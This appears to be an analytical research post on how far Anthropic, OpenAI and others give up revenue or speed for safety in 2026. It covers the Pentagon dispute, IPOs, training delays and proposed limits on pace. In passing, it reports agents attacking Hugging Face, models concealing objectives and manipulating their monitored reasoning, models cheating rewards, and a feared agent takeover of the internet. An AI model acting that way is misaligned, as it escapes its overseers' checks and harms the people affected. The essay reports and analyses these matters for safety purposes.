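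Other safety work besides alignment can also improve the product. A misuse filter can let a company sell a model that its own policy would otherwise keep off the market. Good security protects model weights that cost billions to produce. This work can lower risk, but a company with no interest in safety might well pay for it too, so the spending is weak evidence that a company would make sacrifices for safety.

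The effect of spending more compute on safety also depends on what that compute would otherwise have been used for. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a developer that can take extra safety compute either from customers or from capability research. In this model, taking it from capability research delays new capabilities and gives safety researchers more time, while taking it from customers leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged.

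Gan finds that moving compute from customers to safety work early on lowers an assumed 75% probability of catastrophe to 51% when both the delay and the loss to customers are limited. Also cutting capability research lowered the probability by at most one more percentage point under the best rule Gan tested. Gan also finds that committing in advance to a constant safety share has little downside, unless the safety work itself advances capability. This supports promises like OpenAI's in 2023, provided that the developer defines the share strictly and keeps to it.

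### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Revenue that a company gives up for safety is separate evidence of its commitment, because the company can't produce it by relabelling other spending as safety work. Anthropic's largest known case began with a contract it won in July 2025, worth up to $200 million, to supply AI to the US military. Early in 2026, the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

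On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously used only for firms tied to foreign adversaries. The designation could stop military contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March, but an appeals court in Washington let a parallel designation stand in April. A judge ruled the designation unlawful in August, according to *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026).

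The contract's full value equals only 0.6% of the $33.2 billion that Anthropic earned in the first nine months of 2026. The threat to its other business was much larger. Anthropic's finance chief told the court that the measures could reduce revenue for the year by billions of dollars, though the company had an interest in a high estimate because it was asking for protection from that harm. Revenue more than doubled in the following quarter, so any loss is hard to see in the totals. But Anthropic did not know in February that this growth would come, and it kept its position after the government had spelled out the punishment.

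Anthropic may have acted out of concern for safety, as Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough to run weapons without human control. It may also have cared about its reputation with recruits and customers, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store the next day. A Fudan University analysis argues that Anthropic used its limits on military use to build a reputation for responsibility while moving early into defence work. Anthropic had released special Claude models for national security customers in June 2025, so it objected to two uses, not to military work in general.

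The dispute is good evidence that Anthropic will restrict what a powerful customer does with its models, even at a large expected cost. It is much weaker evidence about whether the company would slow development of those models, where the pressure comes from rivals.

### Costs that OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the order against Anthropic. It agreed to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, but said that the contract and its own technical controls ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Altman soon admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added clearer wording on surveillance. If the controls work as described, OpenAI won the business while keeping limits similar to Anthropic's. Outsiders cannot easily test whether the controls work, because they have no access to the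 classified systems where the military would use the models.

Apart from its delays to training and releases, OpenAI's closest equivalent to Anthropic's lost contract is the monitoring system of August 2026. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the extra compute, so the cost comes out of its own margins, but it has not published a total. For every $1 billion of computing that the system covers, a 20% overhead comes to $200 million, the full value of Anthropic's contract.

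OpenAI had strong reasons to pay for its monitoring system even without a general commitment to safety. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face a month earlier, and another incident could have brought lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of customers. Its own policy also required stronger safeguards for a model that might have reached the Critical level. Anthropic, by contrast, accepted its cost before having a disaster of its own. OpenAI's cost recurs, however, and grows with the amount of work it monitors, so keeping the system running when money is tight would be better evidence of a commitment to safety than introducing it was.

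## Anthropic's public listing and OpenAI's delay

Whether to go public was the largest financial decision Anthropic or OpenAI faced in 2026. Anthropic went public in November and raised $107 billion. OpenAI took the first step toward a listing in June, then postponed it, citing safety.

### From June to September

Anthropic filed confidentially for an IPO days after raising $65 billion at a $965 billion valuation, which put its valuation above OpenAI's for the first time, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Within two weeks, it suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if developers elsewhere agreed and someone could enforce the agreement. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing", or advertising its products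 by stressing how dangerous they are.

At first, the two companies looked likely to list at around the same time. Axios expected OpenAI's prospectus to be public by the time Anthropic set its price, so that investors could compare the two (*Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). But on 25 June the New York Times reported that OpenAI was leaning towards listing in 2027 (Ma, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, 2026).

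In an interview with Fortune on 11 September, Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 and called a listing ill-advised "given everything happening with safety". Estrada (2026) noted in *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* that this was the first on-the-record confirmation of the delay. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic three days before the interview, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July.

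### Why OpenAI waited

Altman's explanation is partly convincing. Managers of a listed company have to defend costly delays to shareholders who can sell the same day. He told Fortune that OpenAI had put up with its complicated structure so it could make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders".

The New York Times report came before both the July attack and the September alarm, which weakens this explanation. Ma writes that a top consideration in June was the IPO of SpaceX, which raised $85 billion. SpaceX's shares jumped at first, valuing the company at $1.8 trillion, and then quickly tumbled. The Iran war, which had pushed up oil prices and inflation forecasts, also unsettled markets, and they were still unsettled in September.

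OpenAI's own finances gave it another reason to wait. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, describes a "down-round trap", in which a company can raise money only at a lower valuation than before. He compares the two companies' third quarters. OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion to Anthropic's $17 billion, and its operating loss was 24 times as large. Based on Anthropic's published loss, that would be:

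24 × $567 million ≈ $13.6 billion

As Pejic says, the two sets of accounts are not fully comparable. He doubts that public investors would value OpenAI anywhere near $1.25 trillion, its latest, already reduced target for private fundraising. Part of his argument rests on how Anthropic's shares performed after the listing, which Altman could not have known in September, although he did know how much money OpenAI was losing.

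In *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, Garfinkle (2026) accepts that the safety fears are valid but wonders whether executives find it easier to discuss a future apocalypse than present concerns. She also notes that the delay has a downside for investors, who have put more than $180 billion into OpenAI and whose chance to sell now looks far off.

The September alarm probably made an already likely delay definite. But a company that expects a poor price loses little by waiting, so the postponement is much weaker evidence that OpenAI sacrificed something for safety than it would have been in a strong market. Altman also set no measurable safety condition for listing. If OpenAI goes public in 2027 as soon as prices allow, with September's safety problems unsolved, the financial explanation for the delay will look more plausible than Altman's.

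### Why Anthropic went ahead

On 14 September, two days after Amodei called for a slower pace, *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar* (Primack, 2026) cited several people who said Anthropic was still likely to list that year. Primack thought the alarm might have strengthened Anthropic's case for listing, because the company could argue that the transparency required of a listed company improves safety. He added that Anthropic still needed the money.

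Anthropic needed money for future compute bills, though not urgently, since it had spent little of what it had already raised. Those bills would average about $45 billion a year, so the $107 billion from the listing would cover a little over two years.

The listing made Anthropic more transparent by leading it to publish its trust agreement, its compute contracts and a quarterly loss. But Anthropic could have published all of these without going public, so transparency is better seen as a benefit of the listing than as the reason for it.

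Primack also gave some cynical interpretations. Slower development could reduce Anthropic's compute spending and so improve its finances. Some people also accuse the company of seeking regulation that would favour it over competitors, and Primack said anyone who believes this should want to own the shares.

Each company's choice therefore suited its finances. Anthropic, which listed, had a higher valuation and far smaller operating losses than OpenAI, which waited. Both then described their choice as good for safety, so the choices are weak evidence of which company is more careful.

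### What Anthropic told investors about catastrophe

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October. Its risk section runs to 69,800 words, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). The next longest in the technology listings Mills compared was that of the quantum computing company Quantinuum, at 50,400 words, and Meta's was 15,600.

Many of the warnings concern competition, debt and other ordinary business risks, but others are unusual. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes Anthropic as writing that people inside the company, as well as outside researchers and regulators, had raised concerns about existential risk. The company said its most capable models could already give "meaningful assistance" to people trying to develop chemical or biological weapons. It called its safeguards "incomplete" and said people had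 already got around them.

Anthropic's S-1 also contains a less familiar warning about the company's own use of Claude, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Claude models write much of the company's code and do a growing part of its research, including safety research. A misaligned model could therefore undermine the work meant to detect misalignment, or introduce vulnerabilities into the training of later models. Anthropic's models have also become better at concealing their objectives, and the company warned that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It also said the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic accident.

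Anthropic also told investors that its principles could cost them money. The clearest example is its dispute with the Pentagon, which Anthropic warned could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled. It also warned that customers might delay or forgo purchases. In September a divided appeals panel in Washington had upheld the government's supply-chain designation despite the August ruling against the designation, and Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

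Growth could also weaken safety. Anthropic wrote that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models, and that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than" its ability to develop matching safeguards. Mowshowitz called recursive self-improvement the core of Anthropic's business plan, since the company told investors it would lose to its rivals without it.

Mowshowitz also concluded from the October prospectus that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did. Five weeks later, however, Anthropic delayed a training run without waiting for other companies.

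He also complained that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only in the passive voice, as a concern that others had raised. In an amended version that NPR quoted, Anthropic stated more directly that sufficiently advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society" if companies do not develop and deploy it responsibly.

Chakravorti (2026) argues in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that Anthropic wrote at length about how investors might lose money but said little about the risks to everyone else. He thinks AI companies should publish a second document for the public.

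The most serious warning about AI, that it could destroy humanity, may also have little effect on a developer's share price. Amodei has put the probability at between 10% and 25%, but extinction would make every other investment worthless too, so the risk gives investors no reason to buy a different company's shares. They can still mark a company down for lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation.

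### The first weeks of trading

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Investors had expected $2 trillion, according to Pejic. In June, Axios had suggested that some investors might discount the stock because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. The lower valuation fits that suggestion, but slower growth in the third quarter could explain it just as well.

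The public offering raised $81.3 billion and a separate private sale brought in another $26 billion. At the offer price, the public offering amounted to only about 5% of the company:

$81.3 billion ÷ $1.5 trillion ≈ 5.4%

Anthropic's shares first traded at $111.50 on 19 November and soon reached about $115, according to the German market report *Anthropic-Aktie mit 56 % Rally in 6 Tagen* (2026). By the end of the day the company was worth $1.75 trillion. The following week the shares fell as low as $73.85, 11% below the offer price. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) noted that technology shares in general had been falling for weeks, so the early slump was probably not due only to Anthropic itself.

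During the recovery, however, Anthropic's shares rose much faster than the market. They gained 11% on Friday 27 November and 15.9% on Monday 30 November. The Nasdaq Composite rose only 1.45% that Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). On 3 December the shares rose another 8.3% to a record close, as the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻 reported in *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (2026).

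The next morning the shares briefly reached another high before dropping sharply. By 9:47 in New York they were down 5.45% at $114.44, according to the same newspaper's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026). The previous day's close was therefore about $121.

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offer price | $83 | AiSeek |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | *Anthropic-Aktie mit 56 % Rally in 6 Tagen* |
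| Following week, low | $73.85 | AiSeek |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | AiSeek |
| 3 December, close | About $121 | 每日经济新闻, by calculation |
| 4 December, high | $124.17 | 每日经济新闻 |
| 4 December, 9:47 am | $114.44 | 每日经济新闻 |

### How investors took the training delay

Investors knew about Anthropic's training delay before trading began on 30 November. Lotz's story is dated 9:07 a.m. New York time, 23 minutes before the market opened. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the shares rose about 7% at the opening, and by the close they had gained more than twice that. With roughly 17 billion shares in existence, the day's rise added about $250 billion to Anthropic's value.

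Investors may not have been rewarding caution, because they also had other news to consider. Over the weekend, rumours had spread that Anthropic had used AI to find a way to defeat encryption. On 1 December the company confirmed a version of this. According to Semblen's *Anthropic delays training of next AI model*, the company said it had found a way to undo a type of encryption based on problems thought too hard even for quantum computers, though with no practical consequences for today's security systems.

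Pejic attributes the rise from about $82 to more than $110 to the encryption news and to Anthropic's inclusion in an MSCI index of large companies. Funds that track an index must buy shares in companies that join it. He does not mention the delay as a cause. Another German report, *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026), predicted that Anthropic's coming entry into the Nasdaq-100 index would push the price up further. The recovery had also begun the week before the announcement.

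The delay therefore did no visible damage to the share price, though its effect cannot be separated from that of the other news. It was also a mild test of investors' reaction, because a model whose training starts six weeks late would not have earned anything for months anyway, whereas holding back a finished model loses sales immediately. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported Amodei's assurance that no security incident had prompted the decision, so investors had no reason to fear a hidden problem.

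### How a listing could weaken safety

Outside investors cannot outvote Anthropic's founders, but they can sell their shares. If the share price fell after a costly safety decision, Anthropic would find it harder to raise money by issuing shares and to recruit people it pays partly in stock.

A lower price would also make the staff poorer. NPR estimates that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold $232 billion of its equity:

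$232 billion ÷ 5,300 ≈ $44 million each

Early employees usually hold far more than recent recruits, but the average gives a sense of the incentive. A price change as large as that of 30 November would make the average employee about $7 million richer or poorer. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, or about $4.4 million on average, so most of their wealth still depends on the share price.

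Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told NPR that she expected the new wealth to raise "the temperature and egos and sense of stakes". Wealth could also make employees more independent. Someone who has just sold $4 million of shares can afford to resign over a safety decision more easily than someone who cannot sell. Private companies create similar incentives. In 2023 a planned share sale gave many OpenAI employees a financial reason to want Altman back. A listing lets employees see every day how each decision affects their wealth.

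The founders have even more at stake. Dario Amodei's fortune rose from just over $14 billion before the IPO to $22.7 billion on the first afternoon of trading, according to Forbes figures that Huamani cited. The founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity limits what they will keep, but they still have a reason to care about the share price because a higher price means larger donations.

The threat of lawsuits could make a listed company either less or more open about safety risks. Shareholders often sue after a sharp fall in the share price, claiming that managers hid bad news, and their lawyers can quote a frank internal safety assessment against the company. Managers might respond by writing less down. But hiding a known risk is dangerous too. Before Anthropic published its prospectus, The State of AI, a commentary site, argued that playing down catastrophic risk could leave the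 company legally exposed. Anthropic's alignment science lead, Evan Hubinger, had already described that risk in public under his own name.

### How a listing could help

A listing requires regular audited accounts and makes false statements riskier for the company. If a prospectus contains a materially false statement, buyers of the shares can sue the company and the directors who signed it. A misleading blog post about safety rarely carries such a penalty. Anthropic's statements to investors about its safeguards are therefore somewhat more credible than the same statements elsewhere, provided they are specific enough to prove false.

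The regulator also requires a company to publish its prospectus and every confidential draft at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Readers can compare the drafts to see whether lawyers strengthened or softened a warning. OpenAI postponed this disclosure when it delayed its listing.

These rules exist to protect investors, so they offer limited protection to everyone else. Investors need to know about a safety failure that threatens revenue, but the law may not require a company to disclose one that endangers outsiders and is unlikely to cost the company anything.

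Anthropic also keeps the money from its listing permanently, because shareholders who lose patience can sell their shares but cannot ask the company for their money back. A private developer that spends faster than it earns has to satisfy new investors every year or so, and a safety delay just before a funding round could be very expensive. With $107 billion more in hand, Anthropic can postpone a product with less fear of running out of cash. Amodei said on the day of the listing that the company's stronger finances would strengthen its resolve "to do the right thing". The founders, who have also promised investors rapid growth, will decide whether to use that freedom.

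### Studies of other industries

Companies that go public may already differ from those that stay private, so comparing the two groups is not enough to show the effect of listing. In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, Bernstein (2015) instead compared American companies that completed an IPO with companies that filed for one and then withdrew. His sample had about 1,800 innovative companies that filed between 1985 and 2003, of which roughly 320 withdrew.

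Even then, weaker companies might be more likely to withdraw. Bernstein therefore used Nasdaq movements in the two months after each filing. A falling market makes a company more likely to withdraw but has little to do with the quality of its research, so its effect on who goes public is almost random.

He found that going public reduced the quality of a company's patents, measured by how often later patents cited them, by about 40%, but did not change the number of patents. Inventors became about 18% more likely to leave, and those who stayed produced less influential work. But the listed companies also hired new inventors and bought more outside technology.

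If AI developers responded the same way, Anthropic might keep publishing as much safety research, but the work might become more routine and some of its best researchers might leave. Its exploratory work on capabilities could also suffer, which might slow the race. But Bernstein's companies were mostly small, and few had anything like Anthropic's control structure. He also found a smaller decline at companies whose chief executive chaired the board, perhaps because those executives had less fear of dismissal. Anthropic's founders are very secure in their positions, and its chair is the chief executive's sister, so its managers may face less pressure than those at the average company he studied.

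*Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) looks at investment instead of patents. The researchers matched listed American companies with private ones of similar size in the same industries. The private companies invested about 6.8% of their assets a year and the listed ones about 3.7%. Listed companies also responded less to new investment opportunities, especially in industries where share prices react strongly to news about profits. The researchers concluded that managers of listed companies cut investment to protect short-term earnings.

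The implications for AI depend on which investment a developer would cut. If investors worried about the cost of compute, a listed developer might build fewer data centres and train new models more slowly. Safety research looks more vulnerable, because it lowers this quarter's profit and much of its benefit goes to people who own no shares. But Anthropic went public to spend far more on compute, and its investors knew that when they bought shares. The average result for ordinary companies may not apply to a company that investors value mainly for its growth.

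OpenAI and Anthropic both filed in June, but only Anthropic completed its listing. Bernstein compares companies that split in this way, but the method depends on market movements unrelated to the company, and OpenAI chose to wait for reasons of its own. With only one company in each group, any later difference in safety could also come from their managers, models or finances.

Several other frontier developers had already joined the stock market, including Google in 2004, Meta in 2012, and xAI through SpaceX's listing in June. The founders of all three have enough votes to resist other shareholders, but the companies' published safety policies differ considerably. Anthropic's listing therefore made it more typical of large American developers, and OpenAI is now the exception.

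## Attempts to slow capability growth

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both called for slower growth in AI capabilities, and both kept training. By November each had a new, unreleased model, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reported from charts the companies had published.

### Anthropic's September essay

Amodei proposed three steps in September. Developers would first accept embedded evaluators. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

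Anthropic adopted only the first step unilaterally. Evaluators can check whether a company keeps to a limit, but their presence doesn't slow capability growth, so the September essay did not commit Anthropic to a slower pace.

Amodei argued for urgency partly because he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. He thought that even one or two extra years of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

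Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic did not promise in its October prospectus to slow down alone, and that it put automated AI research at the centre of its business. Amodei warns against the extreme version of such automation, in which a model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding. These positions are compatible only if Anthropic stops short of that point, and it has not said exactly where it would stop.

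### The measures of 30 November

Anthropic went further at the end of November. It postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January, and would postpone it again if necessary, according to Lotz. More than 100 technical employees moved from building capabilities to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). Their work includes fixing vulnerabilities, setting up restricted computing clusters for sensitive models, and cleaning training data and tasks.

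At the same time, Anthropic also announced a pause on the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research on later models' capabilities.

| Measure | What Anthropic holds back | What can continue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining delay | The large training run for the next model | Smaller-scale research and development |
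| Release pause | General access to new frontier models | Training and internal use |
| 14-day wait | Use of the new model to improve later ones | The same research with older models |

In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, the reader Archimedes asked whether the delay was real. Archimedes suggested that Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved its chips to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick.

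The charts partly support the doubt. Anthropic's internal model from November had a much better pretraining result than its predecessors and scored well above Fable 5.2, its strongest released model. Anthropic therefore began the delay with a new model to refine, which made waiting less of a sacrifice. But it still gave up an earlier start on the next model, and moving 100 specialists takes them away from other work even if the chips stay in use.

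### Why six weeks may buy only days

The AI Futures Project expects the pretraining delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) adds in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the group's model probably underestimates the delay slightly.

The estimate is low because research continues. Staff can still try new training methods on small models, improve existing models with reinforcement learning (training by reward), and use those models to write code and run experiments. The large run in January will benefit from whatever they learn before then. The main loss for later milestones is six weeks of help from the next model.

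A simple calculation, much cruder than the project's model, shows how the effect can shrink to days. Suppose research proceeds at speed 1 with help from today's model and at speed 1 + g with help from the next one. If the next model arrives 42 days late, later results are late by:

42 × g / (1 + g) days

The more AI contributes to research, the more a late model delays it. The delay is about 2.4 days if the next model makes research 6% faster, and 14 days if it makes research 50% faster.

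This calculation leaves out the possibility that the delayed model is the first dangerous one. In that case the world could gain several weeks, minus the time Anthropic makes up through its other research, which Amodei says will be some of the delay but far from all of it. He is talking about when the next model arrives, while the project is estimating when dangerous capabilities arrive, so both can be right. If a rival builds the first dangerous model, however, Anthropic's delay may not postpone the danger at all.

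Lifland expects waiting periods to do more, because they repeat with every new model and directly interrupt the use of AI to build better AI.

| Waiting period | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days, Anthropic's experiment | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, Amodei's proposal for legislation | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

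These figures are uncertain and probably overstate the delay the policy would cause. The 14-day estimate assumes that Anthropic keeps the rule throughout the period of rapid automation, though it has promised only an experiment. The estimate for the longer wait assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. A company that applied the rule only to models it considered significant advances could avoid much of the delay by making many small upgrades.

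### OpenAI's warnings and its research plans

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the essay "An Alien Mind" on 6 September. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI 'An Alien Mind'* (2026). OpenAI relies heavily on reading the reasoning its models write out while they work. Pachocki said this method was becoming less reliable, partly because models were getting better at manipulating that reasoning.

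He promised that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *An Alien Mind*). This sounds stronger than Anthropic's September position because OpenAI promised to hold back alone, but "as needed" lets OpenAI decide when the promise applies.

Constantin (2026) noted in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that OpenAI published figures the same day on how much AI was accelerating its research. The company aimed to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 but admitted it did not know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Kahn (2026) also pointed out in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI had begun rolling out GPT-6 Astra only days earlier. That was about a month after the company announced that Astra might have reached OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks.

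Pachocki wants to continue mainly because he thinks people will need strong AI to defend against dangerous AI. He also hopes that automated researchers will help solve alignment. He wrote that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics but gives priority to the skills needed for self-improvement and automated alignment research, even though this is the kind of capability that most worries him.

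The Chinese commentary *我们不能被硅谷"AI刹车论"吓住* (虎嗅, 2026) objects that OpenAI wants to use a system it doesn't understand to solve the problem of not understanding it. This is a serious difficulty, but people can check some results, such as a formal mathematical proof, without understanding the system that found them. It would be much harder to check a claim that a new model will behave well in situations nobody has tested.

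OpenAI paused some training after the attack on Hugging Face, and it restricted its work on Astra in August. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post believed that safety problems had delayed OpenAI by about six weeks that autumn, but gave no source. By November OpenAI had trained GPT-6.2 Astra and another internal model. The pause and restrictions interrupted particular activities, but there is no public sign that they slowed OpenAI's overall progress for long.

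### Models held back from the public

Developers have more experience delaying releases than delaying training. OpenAI withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 from February to November 2019 because it feared misuse. In July 2025 it postponed an open-weight model to run more safety tests, then released it in early August.

Anthropic had an early version of Claude ready in the summer of 2022 and chose not to release it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and took a large lead with the public. Holding Claude back probably hurt Anthropic's business a great deal and did not prevent a commercial race.

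In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to companies that could use the model to repair their systems, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic also published a 244-page model card, which is a technical and safety report. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that this was the first time the company had published a model card without offering the model commercially.

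The programme had 12 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations, according to the wiki mythos.one. WaveSpeed's *What Is Claude Mythos Preview* quotes a company statement showing that Anthropic had always intended to sell models of this class eventually. The company released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, about two months after announcing the restriction.

Anthropic has since used a split release. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. The public version refuses high-risk requests about cybersecurity and the life sciences or passes them to another model, while vetted organisations get one with looser limits.

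These restrictions gave defenders time to repair software before attackers could use the model. They improve safety and reduce sales, but they don't slow capability growth much. A developer can keep using a restricted model in its own research, and may gain an advantage over rivals who cannot study it. For the same reason, Anthropic's November pause on general releases slows self-improvement less than its 14-day wait, though customers notice the pause more.

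### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google kept its conversational model LaMDA from general use in 2021 and 2022, partly because of worries about safety and its reputation. After ChatGPT's success, Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023. This fits the 2013 race model's prediction that a developer is more careful when it feels comfortably ahead. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined.

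Elon Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and founded xAI the same year. Musk and Altman responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, according to Karpf.

Meta postponed its largest Llama 4 model in 2025, but press reports attributed the delay to disappointing performance. Mark Zuckerberg wrote that year that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly. Restricting open releases limits who can modify a model but does not slow Meta's development of new ones.

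All three companies signed the September White House accord and have publicly agreed with pacing capability growth, but none is known to have postponed a large training run for safety.

### Why training compute is a poor measure of pace

A commitment to slow capability growth requires a way to measure it. Regulators have often used the number of computing operations used to train a model. Caputo (2025) explains that this worked reasonably well when progress came mainly from pretraining, because larger runs needed scarce chips and energy, which governments could track, and researchers could roughly predict what a given run would achieve.

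The EU's AI Act applies extra duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and an American rule of early 2025 set the threshold at 10²⁶ (Kumar and Manning, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, 2025). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms.

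Suppose that every year, better algorithms triple what a developer gets from each operation. After two years, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would match one that needed 9 × 10²⁶ at the start, so the same 10²⁶ limit would permit far more capable models.

This also makes international agreements harder to enforce. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic's count covers both pretraining and later training, and worries that computing clusters too small for inspectors to monitor could soon train dangerous models. A reply points out that "most" still allows Anthropic's largest models to exceed 10²⁶.

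Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers use large amounts of it on the experiments that produce better algorithms. A limit on all compute used for capability research, as Dean and Larsen propose, would therefore slow capability growth more than a limit on each training run.

### Pretraining loss as an alternative

In November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed measuring progress by pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. For each token in a test text, researchers take the probability p that the model gave it based on the tokens before it. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −log p. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69.

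Pachocki expects models with a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test to have further transformative capabilities, though he doesn't know which. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on loss and other measures, and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI to a specified standard.

OpenAI published results for 13 models to start the discussion, although the results show competitors how it is progressing. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. The loss was therefore falling about seven times faster than before in the year OpenAI's chief scientist asked the industry to slow down.

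Kaplan replied with Anthropic's own loss curve and several objections, including that loss does not measure what a model later gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives some of his examples, with scores on a combined capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Almost the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
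| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. It would also have missed an earlier acceleration, because OpenAI's loss was still falling slowly at the time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that growth in its capability index accelerated by 90% around April 2024, as developers turned to reinforcement learning.

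Kaplan also argues that companies could change their loss by adjusting the training data or the format of the test. A limit might also push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which could be the more dangerous way to improve a model because a model that learns from rewards can learn to cheat to get them.

Companies also split text into tokens differently. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, according to *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). If predicting a word has a total loss of 1.2, a model that splits the word into two tokens averages 0.6 per token, while one that splits it into three averages 0.4. A common loss limit that ignored this difference would therefore stop an Anthropic model sooner than an equally capable OpenAI model.

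Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of how a company could cheat a limit on pre-training loss. A model that never produces the letter Z would have an infinite loss, but could still be extremely capable. They also worry that companies would keep discovering better algorithms while the limit held, then use them all at once when it ended. They still support a loss limit with an independent referee, because it would delay some progress and companies could improve the rule later.

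I think a flawed limit could help, provided nobody treats it as a full measure of danger. Anthropic wants to combine several measures, including overall capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI accelerates research. These measures come closer to what people fear, but each requires more judgement than loss does, which gives a company more room to dispute the result.

### How much of the research AI does

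OpenAI reported that in August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Its median researcher spent more than $600 a day on computing for agents, and one at the 90th percentile spent more than $7,000. OpenAI also concluded that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction.
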